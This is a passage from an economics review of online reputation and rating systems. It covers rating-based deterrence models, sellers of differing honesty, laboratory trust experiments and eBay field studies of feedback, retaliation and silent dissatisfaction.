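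The only false reports are therefore positives for late pizzas. The restaurant limits how many there can be. A customer gains 1 from a hot pizza and loses 1 on a late one without a refund, and she can always get 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 by eating out. If a share g of her orders arrives late without a refund, she gains at most (1 − g) − g, or 1 − 2g. She stays only if this is at least 0.8, so g can be at most 10%, and at least 90% of the ratings on record are correct. In general, unless the alternative costs almost the same,

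**share of false reports ≤ extra cost of the alternative / value of good service**.

If the restaurant charged 1.1, the limit would fall to 5%. A customer with no good alternative has to put up with more.

If the pizzeria delivers late as often as she will tolerate, it earns about 0.27 per order instead of 0.19, and she gets no more than she would at the restaurant. It can keep her at this limit by threatening to stop serving her properly if she complains. The damage a negative rating would do to its reputation doesn't affect the limit, since she never leaves one.

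### A reputation for complaining

A customer who always complained would get better service, but the pizzeria has no reason to believe an ordinary customer who promises to pay the fine every time. This changes if it thinks some customers always report the truth. An ordinary customer can then imitate them, and Jurca and Faltings calculate how long the pizzeria will keep testing her.

Suppose a negative rating costs the pizzeria 2.5 and delta is 0.95. Delivering late without a refund gains it 1. If the customer lets this pass, the pizzeria learns that it can exploit her, which is worth another 1.57 over her future orders. If she complains, it loses 2.5 and treats her well from then on. The gamble is worthwhile only if the pizzeria thinks the chance of a complaint is below 63%.

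Each complaint also makes it more likely that she is one of the honest customers. If the pizzeria thought the chance of a complaint was no more than 63%, a complaint multiplies the probability that she is honest by at least 1/0.63, or 1.58. Starting from 20%, a fourth such complaint would push that probability above 100%, which is impossible, so the pizzeria cheats her at most three times. Starting from 40%, it cheats her at most once.

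When one complaint is enough, ordinary customers rarely leave bad service unreported. A customer who reports a late pizza pays a fine of 0.01 and gets good service from then on, so she stays quiet only if she expects to lose less than that in future. By the paper's formula, at most about 0.05% of orders then get false reports, a tenth of the figure that Jurca and Faltings quote. A smaller fine would lower this limit further.

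This result requires strong assumptions. The pizzeria has to believe that four in ten customers would always complain, and a negative rating has to cost it as much as it earns on 13 orders. If it believed that only one in ten would always complain, the penalty would have to be about 6.6, or the profit on 35 orders, for one complaint to be enough. Jurca and Faltings also concede that a customer who mistakenly gave a single positive rating for a late pizza would lose their reputation for honesty.

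### Malicious customers

A fine of 0.01 will not stop somebody who wants to harm the pizzeria, such as a rival's accomplice. But honest and ordinary customers never leave a negative after good service, so the attacker's first false negative identifies her. The pizzeria has to accept every order, but from then on it can take her money, make no effort and refund her. She then has no chance to rate again, and the pizzeria loses nothing on those orders.

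A malicious customer can do more harm if ordinary customers sometimes leave a negative by mistake. The pizzeria earns 0.19 on each order and loses 2.5 on each negative, so it will keep serving someone who leaves false negatives on up to 7.6% of orders. A malicious customer can pass for a careless one up to that rate. Jurca and Faltings recommend clearer rating forms, since the fewer mistakes ordinary customers make, the sooner a malicious one stands out. They also suggest asking only for negatives, as Dellarocas's policy on missing ratings in effect does. But the extra effort of complaining would then make it harder for customers to build a reputation for honesty.

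The defence also assumes that customers cannot easily change names. A malicious customer who opens a new account for each order can get a hot pizza and leave a false negative rating every time. Each false rating costs her 0.01 and the pizzeria 2.5.

Sellers can also exploit new accounts. If buyers see only recent ratings, a seller can cheat a real customer and then sell to himself under false names until the negative rating disappears. In the running example, with one rating shown, a fake sale that replaces a negative is worth 1.32 to him, so the marketplace would need a fee of that size to stop him. If ten ratings are shown and each new one replaces one of them at random, a new positive removes a lone negative only one time in ten, and the fake sale is worth 0.13. Even with five negatives, it is worth only 0.66. A longer record adds nothing when every sale is real, but it makes this fraud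 less profitable.

### Where the mechanism fits

The refund-and-fine mechanism requires customers who return often and a seller who finds out when the service has failed. Jurca and Faltings suggest barbers, courier firms with business clients, hotels near an office that a traveller visits regularly, and suppliers within a supply chain. In these markets, a false negative may not lower the price of the customer's own next purchase. If buyers see only the last N ratings and more than N other sales come between her purchases, her negative will no longer be visible when she returns.

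Jurca and Faltings accept that the mechanism does not suit ordinary online retail, where most customers buy from a given seller only once. An eBay seller may also not know that the post has lost a parcel until the buyer complains, so he can't admit the failure first.

If sellers could see how a customer had rated other sellers, she would have to build a reputation for honest reporting only once, and even a seller she had never dealt with would have reason to expect a complaint if he cheated her. Jurca and Faltings leave open how a market could share this information.

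## Does the result survive when sellers differ in ability or honesty?

Most sellers discussed so far have been opportunists, who keep their promises only when cheating would earn them less. Other sellers are honest and always make the effort, whatever it does to their profits. Economists call them commitment types. If buyers can't tell the two apart, ratings serve as signals of a seller's type as well as sanctions for cheating.

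### Why an opportunist imitates an honest seller

Suppose buyers think there is a 1% chance that the seller is honest and, for now, that they learn after each sale whether he made the effort. An opportunist who always makes the effort looks exactly like an honest seller. Each time he makes the effort when buyers thought it at most 90% likely, their belief that he is honest grows by a factor of at least 1/0.9. Starting from 1%, the belief can grow this way at most 43 times without passing 100%. In all other sales, buyers are more than 90% sure of effort, and in the running example they bid more than 2.46.

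Pei traces this argument to a 1989 paper by Fudenberg and Levine, separate from their work on payoff ceilings. The argument is that the opportunist could imitate the honest seller in every sale, so in any equilibrium he earns at least as much as he would by doing so, even if he doesn't always imitate.

Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation When Strategies Are Imperfectly Observed*, extend the guarantee to noisy evidence such as ratings. If the seller always makes the effort, nine ratings in ten are positive, and buyers who expected fewer become more confident that he is honest. As delta approaches 1, his payoff in every equilibrium approaches the most he could earn by committing publicly, which is the first best of 1.70 per sale.

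A standard limit on how much ratings can surprise buyers in total gives minimum earnings for less patient sellers. With a 1% chance that the seller is honest, an opportunist whose delta is 0.95 earns at least 0.97 per sale in any equilibrium, so universal distrust, which would pay him 0.30, is no longer an equilibrium. With delta at 0.999, he earns at least 1.59, more than the 1.575 ceiling that applies when buyers know he is an opportunist. He can exceed that ceiling because a positive rating now raises buyers' trust in him, whereas under pure moral hazard buyers could only punish him.

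### Why the motive fades

The guarantee covers a seller's whole career, evaluated at his first sale. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) shows that the effect behind the guarantee is temporary. When ratings are noisy and buyers see the whole history, they eventually identify an opportunist with probability 1.

The reason is easiest to see if bids depend only on how likely buyers think it is that the seller is honest. Suppose buyers were certain that even an opportunist would make the effort in the next sale. Both types would then produce the same ratings, so buyers would learn nothing from the rating, and the following price would be the same whether it was positive or negative. The opportunist would therefore have no reason to make the effort. So he must cheat at least some of the time, which makes his ratings slightly worse than an honest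 seller's, and buyers can detect the difference from a long enough record. Cripps and colleagues prove the result for every Nash equilibrium, including those in which bids depend on the history in other ways.

A very good reputation also weakens the punishment for cheating. Suppose buyers are 99.9% sure that the seller is honest and expect any opportunist to cheat. One negative, which they blame on the post, lowers their belief to 99.1% and the price by about 0.02, but deterrence requires a loss of 1.32. An opportunist therefore loses almost nothing by cheating once, though repeated cheating does eventually expose him. If buyers know that opportunists cheat in one sale in ten, they need roughly 310 sales to go from 99% sure that such a seller is honest to 99% sure that he isn't.

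Noise is essential here. If buyers saw effort directly, a single lapse would expose the opportunist and could cost him all trust, so he might keep up the imitation forever.

The guarantee and the fading are compatible because the guarantee weakens as buyers become less confident that the seller is honest. With delta at 0.999, the same calculation gives him a minimum of 1.59 per sale when buyers think there is a 1% chance he is honest, but only 1.52 when they think the chance is one in a million. At any fixed delta, their belief eventually falls too low for the guarantee to help him.

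Cripps and colleagues show that behaviour converges to an equilibrium of the game without honest sellers, which is one of pure moral hazard. That equilibrium is not necessarily a good one. Under a technical assumption, they construct equilibria in which the opportunist, with probability close to 1, ends up cheating every buyer. Early customers of a new shop may therefore do much better than later ones. To avoid this, they suggest modelling sellers whose types change over time, as when a shop changes hands without buyers knowing, so that buyers remain uncertain about the seller's type.

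### Grades that keep buyers uncertain

A platform can also preserve the uncertainty by limiting what buyers see. Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, studies a central mechanism that receives every rating but shows buyers no past ratings. Instead, it announces one of a finite number of grades each period, using a fixed rule to compute the grade from the ratings.

A buyer who sees only a grade averages over all the histories that could have led to it. If honest sellers sometimes hold that grade too, her belief about this seller's honesty does not change with how long he has been trading. The next rating can still move him to a grade that buyers trust more or less, so he has as much at stake in his thousandth sale as in his tenth. Ekmekci proves that, if there is some initial chance that the seller is honest, a suitable rating rule has an equilibrium in which the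 seller's expected payoff is close to the first best after every history. Some other rules make almost all buyers better off and the seller worse off.

The simplest system of this kind shows only the last rating. Suppose a fifth of the sellers in the running example are honest. If all opportunists cheated, a seller would have a 69% chance of being honest after a positive rating and a 3% chance after a negative one. Bids would be 1.96 and 0.36, and the gap of 1.60 would make effort worthwhile. But if opportunists always made the effort, ratings would give buyers no information about honesty and the gap would vanish. If opportunists behave the same way whatever their last rating, they are indifferent between making the effort and cheating when they make the effort in about 5.5% of sales, with bids of 1.81 and 0.50.

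This gap does not shrink with age. It also survives small private differences in costs, unlike Dellarocas's price cut with one rating on display, because buyers now have a reason to distrust a seller with a negative rating. But the opportunist earns only about 0.69 per sale from a clean record, and he cheats most of his customers. Forgetting past ratings preserves his incentive to provide quality, but the rule for assigning grades has to make that incentive strong enough.

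Pei's sellers do well even with a one-sale record because buyers see effort with little or no error and effort costs a seller less when buyers trust them. A seller willing to work to rebuild a lost reputation among distrustful buyers therefore has even more reason to work to protect a good one among trusting buyers, so a clean record reliably predicts effort.

Under pure moral hazard, a short record neither helps nor hurts, because buyers learn nothing useful from old ratings. When some sellers are honest, a short or coarse record can help, because it keeps buyers from identifying the sellers who aren't. Ekmekci confirms that without honest types, censoring the record cannot raise payoffs. Publishing ratings in batches, as in Dellarocas, can raise payoffs only because it hides the ratings from the seller too, so it does not contradict Ekmekci's result.

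### Recent models with both problems

Theory from 2025 and 2026 mostly finds that the motive to imitate is fragile. In *Quality at Stale Prices* (2025), an opportunistic firm has a reason to supply quality only while its posted price lags behind its changing reputation. The market eventually learns the firm's type, and the firm stops supplying quality. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) studies drivers whose quality passengers don't know. The first few reviews change passengers' beliefs the most, so drivers' effort is highest at the start and falls as reviews accumulate. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026), a seller knows an item's condition and can lie about it, and some complaints never reach the public score. If buyers allow for the missing complaints, the seller does best by always being honest or always deceiving, and gains nothing from managing the score.

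In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025), each person has two meetings, one when young and one when old, and a one-bit record. A young person who cheats a cooperative partner carries a mark into the second meeting. When cheating a cooperator yields 1.5 times as much as mutual cooperation, young opportunists never cooperate if fewer than a third of people are honest, and always cooperate with unmarked partners if at least half are. A 1% chance of honesty does not make opportunists cooperate here, because nobody has a long future in which to profit from imitating honest people.

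When cheating pays three times as much, the outcome also depends on expectations. If 60% of people are honest, opportunists may all cooperate or all cheat. Cooperation spreads if people expect more than 24% of young opportunists to cooperate, and collapses if they expect fewer. If 65% are honest, this threshold drops to about 6%.

Li and Lukyanov also let the platform clear some marks before the second meeting, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. Clearing every mark removes it. This is consistent with Ekmekci's result, because Ekmekci's platform hides old information but still lets the latest rating matter, whereas clearing every mark in Li and Lukyanov's model erases the only rating that could be used to punish anyone.

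Sellers who can erase their own records do more damage. In Pei's model, opportunists can easily delete evidence of bad quality. They still have a reason to build a reputation, but it earns them almost nothing. Because bad records disappear, buyers can judge a seller only by the length of his good record. If sellers stay in the market long, honest ones usually have long records, which makes a short record suspicious. A newcomer then has to make so many sales while buyers trust him little that his career is worth little more than if nobody ever trusted him. This happens even when only a small fraction of sellers are opportunists.

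Wanting to look honest can also distort a seller's choices. *Bad Reputation with Simple Rating Systems* builds on a 2003 model by Ely and Välimäki, in which an expert such as a mechanic recommends the wrong repair because it looks more honest. Customers foresee this, and the market may break down. In this setting, ratings with a finite memory do better than a complete record or no record.

### How fast buyers could learn on eBay

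Whether the result survives depends on how quickly ratings reveal a seller's type. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) estimates this speed with a model fitted to eBay data on sellers who started in March 2011. After 25 sales, when a seller has about 17 ratings, the model correctly classifies more than 95% of sellers as high or low quality.

Some of the model's inputs come from a survey of 1,000 American online shoppers, described in a 2023 draft of the paper. On average, respondents thought that 69% of new eBay sellers were high quality, and that buyers had a good experience 88% of the time with a high-quality seller and 49% of the time with a low-quality one. In the model, buyers leave a rating at least 74% of the time after a good experience, but may leave one as little as 7% of the time after a bad one. They are more likely to leave a rating if the purchase changed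 their opinion of the seller.

Learning is fast despite this bias because the simulated buyers know which sales have no rating and count a missing rating against the seller. An unrated sale is nearly twice as likely to come from a low-quality seller. Real buyers see a score and a percentage, so the 95% figure better describes what eBay could work out. The figure is also sensitive to the model. An earlier version, *When and Why Do Buyers Rate in Online Markets?*, put the requirement at about 100 sales.

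The model also fixes each seller's quality, so a low-quality seller does not try to pass for a better one. An opportunist who cheats in one sale out of ten would take far longer to detect.

### When pure moral hazard is a fair simplification

Dellarocas's restriction to equally able sellers is reasonable for simple tasks, such as posting a parcel, and for established sellers whom buyers already understand. The learning phase matters more to sellers who discount future sales more heavily. If learning takes 25 sales, those sales carry about 2.5% of the total weight in a seller's plans when his discount factor, delta, is 0.999, but 72% when it is 0.95.

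The model is misleading when effort can't make up for lack of skill. Suppose a clumsy seller disappoints 51% of buyers when he tries and 90% when he doesn't. Ratings can profitably sustain his effort only if w/c is at least 5.9, compared with 1.41 in the running example. Buyers need to avoid such a seller, because threatening him achieves little.

Real markets contain both problems. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) find that eBay sellers differ persistently. After eBay made it easier for buyers to report bad experiences in 2008, poorly rated sellers improved but remained worse than the others.

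A marketplace whose sellers differ therefore takes a risk if it relies on Dellarocas's finding that displaying a single rating is enough. On the survey's figures, a single truthful rating classifies 77% of sellers correctly, while assuming that every seller is high quality classifies 69% correctly. A platform can avoid much of this loss of information by keeping the full history for itself, using it to remove the least able sellers, and showing buyers a short record of the rest.

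## Do experiments and real marketplaces bear the theory out?

In a laboratory, an experimenter can give buyers a complete and truthful record of sellers' conduct. No marketplace has such a record, so the laboratory is the simplest place to test whether buyers punish cheats and whether sellers respond. Data from eBay show how much of this behavior persists when buyers can withhold feedback and sellers can retaliate.

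### Strangers, ratings and regular partners

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, had 144 students trade by computer for 30 rounds, taking turns as buyer and seller. In each round, a buyer and a seller each started with 35 cents. The buyer could keep her money or send it to the seller, who then chose whether to ship. Shipping cost him 20 cents and gave her an item worth 50, so both finished with 50 cents. If he kept her money and shipped nothing, he finished with 70 cents and she finished with nothing.

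A third of the students traded in a strangers market, where buyers never met the same seller twice and knew nothing about a seller's past. Another third traded under the same rules, except that buyers saw every shipping decision the seller had made. The rest traded with one fixed partner for all 30 rounds.

| | Strangers | Strangers with feedback | Fixed partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers place an order | 37% | 56% | 83% |
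| Sellers fill the order | 36% | about 70% | over 80% |
| Meetings that end in a completed trade | about 13% | just under 40% | about 70% |
| Order rate if the seller filled his last order | no record | 65% | 97% |
| Order rate if he did not | no record | 33% | 36% |

The approximate figures follow from the order rates and two ratios in the paper. Feedback produced 2.8 times as many completed trades as no feedback, and fixed partners completed 1.8 times as many trades as traders with feedback.

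Trade in the feedback and partners markets held up until the last two rounds and then collapsed. The students knew that round 30 was the last, so by Klein and Leffler's argument about a known last sale, nobody should have traded. The late collapse implies that most sellers shipped because they had future orders to protect. Some shipped without that reason. Sellers in the strangers market filled 36% of orders although no later buyer would know. Bolton and colleagues point out that if buyers believe that a few such sellers exist, the others have a reason to imitate them until near the end.

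Ratings had the effect the theory predicts, but a weaker one. Under the standard theory, the feedback and partners markets should have done equally well, because it makes no difference whether a buyer learns of a seller's conduct from her own dealings or from a record.

A rough calculation suggests why they did not. Suppose buyers look only at the seller's last order. In the feedback market, a seller who has just cheated gets an order on 33% of his turns, so he waits about three turns for the next one. A seller who had shipped would receive about two orders in that time. Cheating therefore loses him one order, worth 15 cents in profit, but saves him 20 cents. With a fixed partner, he would lose 1.7 orders, or about 26 cents, which is enough to deter him. Buyers in the feedback market also held older failures against a seller, which added to the penalty, but they punished less than regular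 partners did.

Part of the reason is that buyers judged sellers by how other sellers had treated them. Buyers whose last purchase never arrived ordered from a seller with a good last rating 58% of the time, compared with 67% for buyers whose last purchase did arrive. Good experiences also made buyers more forgiving of sellers with a bad last rating. A seller's competitors therefore share some of the trust he earns by being honest and some of the trust he loses by cheating. Buyers in Dellarocas's model purchase only once, so they have no such experience to draw on.

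Buyers also trusted newcomers too much. Sellers with no record got orders 77% of the time, yet buying from them returned 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents a buyer kept by not ordering. Dellarocas's rule that a newcomer should start with the worst record would have protected these buyers, but they would have had to change their habits to follow it.

The experiment had no accidents and the computer recorded every decision correctly, so a bad rating proved that the seller had cheated. The results support exclusion as a threat, but they don't test the more peculiar claim that buyers will punish a seller for what everyone knows was bad luck.

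### How much of the record do buyers use?

Dellarocas found that displaying one rating works as well as displaying a full history, but this is harder to test on eBay, which displays many. Bolton and colleagues describe an experiment by Keser (2002) that varied how much of a partner's rating history traders saw. Trust and honesty both rose significantly when traders saw only the most recent rating. When traders saw all the earlier ratings, efficiency was higher for a while in the middle of the game.

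That result is fairly favorable to the single rating, though it is not the exact equality the theory predicts. Keser's traders could meet the same partner more than once and chose whether to leave a rating, so the comparison with Dellarocas's market is loose. The students also presumably differed in honesty, and a longer record helps when buyers have something to learn about the seller.

Buyers who see a seller's full record give recent behavior more weight, so they act somewhat as if they saw only a short record. In Bolton and colleagues' estimates, a failure to ship the latest order reduced a seller's chance of getting an order about five times as much as an earlier failure did. Bolton and colleagues conclude that a marketplace should not rely on a running total alone. A total hides the recent failures that buyers care about, and as it grows, each new sale changes it less, so the seller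 has more and more to gain by exploiting his reputation.

### What a good record sells for

In real marketplaces, sellers with better records also tend to write better descriptions, answer questions faster and stock better goods, so a higher price may reflect any of these rather than the record itself. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) lists fifteen earlier studies of eBay, with mixed results. Most find that positive ratings raise prices or the chance of a sale, and three find no such effect. One study of collectible coins estimates that going from two negatives to three cuts the price by 11%, while others find that negatives have little or no effect.

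Resnick and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on eBay to isolate the effect of a seller's feedback record. Their co-author John Swanson was a vintage postcard dealer there with a feedback score of more than 2,000 and a single negative. He prepared matched pairs of lots and sold one lot from each pair under his own name and the other under one of seven new names. The lots in each pair were assigned to the names at random and went on sale in different weeks.

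Across 198 pairs, 63% of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56% of those listed under the new names. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots under the established name. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 17%.

The experiment shows how buyers respond to a seller's record but not how sellers behave, because Swanson gave the same service under every name. The premium would keep a less scrupulous seller honest only if he would lose enough of it after one bad sale. Spread evenly over 2,000 ratings, the premium comes to about 0.004% of the price per rating. Even if one more positive rating raised every later price by that amount, it would be worth only about 4% of a single sale to a seller with a discount factor (delta) of 0.999. At that rate, ratings can deter cheating only if a negative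 rating loses the seller far more than a positive one earns.

Resnick and colleagues also tried to measure this. They bought lots from three of the new names and left one or two negatives for each, complaining that the item was not as described or was in worse condition than listed. Swanson then sold 35 more pairs, with one lot in each pair sold under a name with negatives and the other under a name without. To the researchers' surprise, the negatives made no difference to what buyers were willing to pay.

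This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the test was weak. With Dellarocas's values for eBay and ten ratings on display, one negative should lower the price by about a tenth of the cost of effort. If good quality is worth a quarter more than that cost, the drop is about 8% of the price. With 198 pairs, the main experiment only just detected a difference of that size. With 35 pairs, the margin of error would be more than twice as wide.

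Another study raises a similar doubt about how strongly buyers respond to ratings. Jin and Kato bought ungraded baseball cards on eBay and had a professional agency grade them. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2005) reports that sellers with better ratings described their cards more honestly, but the price differences did not fully compensate buyers for expected losses from dishonest sellers.

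### After the first negative

To see whether sellers respond to ratings, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) followed the same eBay sellers over time, reconstructing their histories from feedback pages and estimating sales from the number of ratings. They report that a seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before his first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. Later negatives came 25% faster than the first and reduced sales much less.

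The 2005 draft covers 819 sellers of coins, laptops and Beanie Babies, a collectable soft toy. It compares the four weeks before each negative rating with the four weeks after. Sellers are more likely to get a negative in a busy period, so some of the slowdown after the first one may be a return to normal. But that should also cause a slowdown after the second and third negatives, where Cabral and Hortaçsu find no reliable fall.

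Among sellers with several negatives, the first came after 241 sales on average and the second after another 189. For laptops, the figures were 93 and 59. Cabral and Hortaçsu checked whether buyers had become quicker to complain about sellers who already had a negative. The buyers who left second negatives were about as critical in their other ratings as those who left first ones. Sellers were no more likely to retaliate against a first negative than against later ones. A student who read pairs of comments in random order judged the second negative nastier in 51% of pairs. Cabral and Hortaçsu conclude that the sellers' behavior changed, rather than the buyers'.

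Dellarocas's equilibrium predicts this, since a seller with a negative on display makes the effort less often. The predicted size is also about right. Suppose a careful seller gets a negative once in 241 sales, a careless seller gets one 99% of the time, thirty ratings are on display and delta is 0.999. The formulas then imply that the second negative comes about 183 sales after the first if w/c is 3, and about 147 sales after it if w/c is 1.5.

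The response of sales to negative ratings fits the theory less well. In Dellarocas's model, every negative lowers the price by the same amount, which in this example is only about 3.5% of c. On eBay, the first negative hurt sales a lot and the next ones hurt them little. Learning explains this better. A spotless record suggests that the seller may be honest, and the first negative weakens that belief most. The seller then has less reputation to protect and takes less care. Cabral and Hortaçsu prefer an explanation of this kind to one that relies only on what traders expect of one another. In an earlier model, from the 2004 version of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, a first negative reduces both the seller's reputation and his effort.

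The same data also fit a simpler explanation in which sellers don't choose their effort. If a seller's ability can decline without buyers knowing, his first negative rating will often be a sign that it has, and more will follow. Neither sales growth nor the timing of negative ratings can rule this out.

The behaviour of departing sellers is better evidence that choice matters. By January 2004, 256 of the 819 sellers had stopped selling or no longer had a valid account. Sellers with few positives were much more likely to leave. The predicted chance of exit was about 60% for a seller with three positives and 20% for one with 55. Among sellers who left, 4.4% of the ratings from their last 25 sales were negative, compared with 1.6% over their whole careers. One seller with 22,755 positives received 11 negatives in the last 25 sales.

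In theory, a seller who knows he is about to leave should cheat every time. The averages imply that departing sellers picked up less than one extra negative each, so few can have cheated every time. Perhaps most did not plan their exit, or did not want to cheat. Causation may also run the other way, with some sellers quitting because a string of complaints had hurt their business.

Many sellers also got around the distrust of newcomers by starting as buyers. The share who did so ranged from 22% of laptop sellers to 38% of Beanie Baby sellers. Buyers could earn positive ratings by paying promptly, and eBay added these to the same score, so these sellers had a record before their first sale. Such ratings were easy to earn and did not show whether a seller would ship.

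### When eBay stopped sellers from retaliating

A change in eBay's rules gives clearer evidence than sellers' histories because it applied to good and bad sellers alike. From May 2008, sellers could leave buyers only a positive rating or none, so they could no longer answer a negative rating with one of their own.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, measured sellers' conduct using a second set of ratings that eBay had added a year before the May 2008 change. Buyers could give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay published only averages, so sellers could not identify and retaliate against buyers who marked them down. The rules for star ratings stayed the same in May 2008, so a rise in the average after that date should reflect better service.

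The average had been flat and then rose by 0.058 stars, from 4.706 to 4.764. Because eBay's star ratings are bunched near the top, the gain was enough to move a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers who had been below the median improved by 0.090 stars and the others by 0.032.

The change did not drive bad sellers out. About 1.2% of sellers left each month beforehand, and Klein and colleagues find no significant change in that rate, even among sellers with below-median ratings. Sellers did not receive fewer ratings either. Klein and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to less moral hazard, meaning that the same sellers took more care. This may not have taken much effort, since the most common complaint in a sample of earlier negative ratings, at 43%, was poor communication.

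eBay changed the rules for everybody at once, so there is no group of unaffected sellers to compare with. The conclusion that service improved depends on the timing of the rise in star ratings and on the assumption that buyers did not start giving more stars for the same service. One likely bias would make the rise look too small. Buyers could leave stars only along with an ordinary rating, so if the end of retaliation encouraged more unhappy buyers to rate, the average should have gone down. Saeedi and co-authors, in a study based on a chapter of Saeedi's 2012 thesis, also find that overall marketplace quality improved after the ban on retaliation.

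This is the strongest field evidence that ratings can discipline sellers, but Dellarocas's best equilibrium doesn't predict it. In that equilibrium, each complaint costs the seller less when more dissatisfied buyers complain. With one rating on display and silence counted as positive, the smaller loss per complaint cancels the effect of more complaints, and the seller cheats as often as before. The improvement suggests that sellers had too little to fear before 2008. Either their margins were too thin for the price cut after a complaint to deter cheating when so few buyers complained, or buyers react to a negative out of habit and don't adjust to how often others complain.

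### Why are negative ratings so rare?

Resnick and Zeckhauser examined 36,233 randomly chosen eBay transactions and found that fewer than 1% of buyers' ratings were negative or neutral. They suspected that fear of retaliation was part of the reason. With Miller, they took the lack of variety as a sign that the ratings conveyed little information.

Dellarocas offers the opposite explanation, that negative ratings are rare because the mechanism works. Sellers make the effort, so few buyers have reason to complain. To test this, Dellarocas sets alpha to 0.01 and beta to 0.99 and assumes that the site displays thirty ratings, that half of all buyers leave a rating, and that sellers' margins are just high enough for the price cut to work. The model then predicts that 0.98% of ratings will be negative, and Dellarocas presents the match with the data as support for both the model and eBay's system.

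The match is less close than it looks, because the two percentages have different bases. The model counts buyers who leave no rating as positive, so its 0.98% is a share of all sales, while Resnick and Zeckhauser's figure is a share of the ratings buyers left. Half of the model's buyers leave no rating, so it implies that about 2% of the ratings left will be negative. Higher profit margins would lower this towards 1%, the rate at which careful sellers disappoint buyers (alpha), but no further. To fit the data, alpha has to be below 0.01. This is possible, and Dellarocas suggests "0.01 or less", but nobody had measured it. Negatives would also be rare in a market full of naturally honest sellers, with or without a rating system, so their rarity is consistent with the theory but does little to confirm it.

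Three years later, Dellarocas helped produce the best evidence for the rival view. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, analysed 51,062 auctions of rare coins. Buyers rated 68% of their purchases, and 99% of those ratings were positive. Buyers and sellers could rate each other, and either could go first or give no rating. Dellarocas and Wood counted how often each combination occurred and worked out which mix of private satisfaction and reporting habits would most likely produce those counts. They estimate that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% were very dissatisfied.

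On those estimates, about 10,800 buyers in the sample were dissatisfied to some degree, but only 354 of them, or about 3%, left a negative or neutral rating. Mildly dissatisfied buyers were less likely to report than satisfied ones, while very dissatisfied buyers were more willing to report. A positive rating from the seller also made a satisfied buyer more likely to leave one in return and a mildly dissatisfied buyer more likely to leave no rating.

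If mild dissatisfaction counts as bad quality, these numbers imply that the price cut does not work as a deterrent. With silence counted as positive and only 3% of dissatisfied buyers reporting, w/c would have to be above 30 for the price cut to work, even with Dellarocas's favourable values for alpha and beta. If only strong dissatisfaction counts, bad outcomes are as rare as the published ratings suggest, and the theory seems to hold up.

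The model has only two outcomes and treats the worse one as worthless, which fits a parcel that never arrives better than a coin in slightly worse condition than described. Buyers in the coin auctions made a similar distinction. Of their negative comments, 40% were about items that never arrived and 35% about disappointing quality, compared with 7% and 50% of their neutral comments. Ratings on eBay probably deter theft better than they deter flattering descriptions or careless packing.

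Buyers had reason to fear retaliation. In Cabral and Hortaçsu's draft, a buyer who left a negative had a 40% chance of getting one back, compared with 10% for a buyer who left a neutral rating. When eBay announced the ban on retaliation in January 2008, it said that sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers. Klein and colleagues report that negatives rose at first after the ban took effect, but they stayed uncommon. A year later, the average account in that sample still had 99.5% positive ratings for the previous twelve months. This figure somewhat overstates how content buyers were, because it includes ratings that people received as buyers, which by then could only be positive.

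### Bad purchases that nobody rates

Many eBay buyers with complaints still left no negative rating after the threat of retaliation was gone. Nosko and Tadelis used eBay's internal data to examine sales by American users in October 2011, more than three years after the ban. According to *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), a post on the economics blog Digitopoly, buyers left a negative rating on 0.39% of that month's 44 million transactions and opened a formal dispute on 1%. Even if every negative rating was on a disputed purchase, at least 61% of disputed purchases had none.

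Buyers no longer had to fear a bad rating in return, so something else kept them quiet. Digitopoly reports the explanation that complaining is still riskier for a buyer than giving praise, because an angry seller may harass or even sue her.

This makes it hard to know how a marketplace should treat buyers who leave no rating. Taobao, a large Chinese marketplace, automatically records a positive rating when the seller has rated the buyer positively and the buyer leaves no rating, which is close to what Dellarocas advised eBay to do. In *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, Tadelis doubts that silence means satisfaction, and notes that the share of eBay buyers who leave ratings had fallen from more than 80% in the site's earlier days to about 65% by 2016. The policy relies on cheated buyers complaining often enough. The 2011 figures suggest that many do not, and where sellers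 differ, counting silence as praise also hides which sellers disappoint buyers who don't complain.

Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, add that a buyer may judge the whole platform by one transaction, much as the students in Bolton and colleagues' experiment did. A disappointing seller may thus drive the buyer off eBay without suffering any penalty himself, because most of her later purchases there would have been from other sellers.

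Nosko and Tadelis therefore built a measure of seller quality that buyers cannot see and changed eBay's search results to show some users more listings from sellers who scored well on it. Chicago Booth reports that these users were significantly more likely than a control group to buy on eBay again. If the platform kept to such a ranking, a seller with many unhappy customers would lose sales even if none of them complained in public. Like a ban, this penalty does not depend on buyers' willingness to carry it out, but it avoids expelling sellers for an accident, since they can slip a few places in the rankings and climb back.
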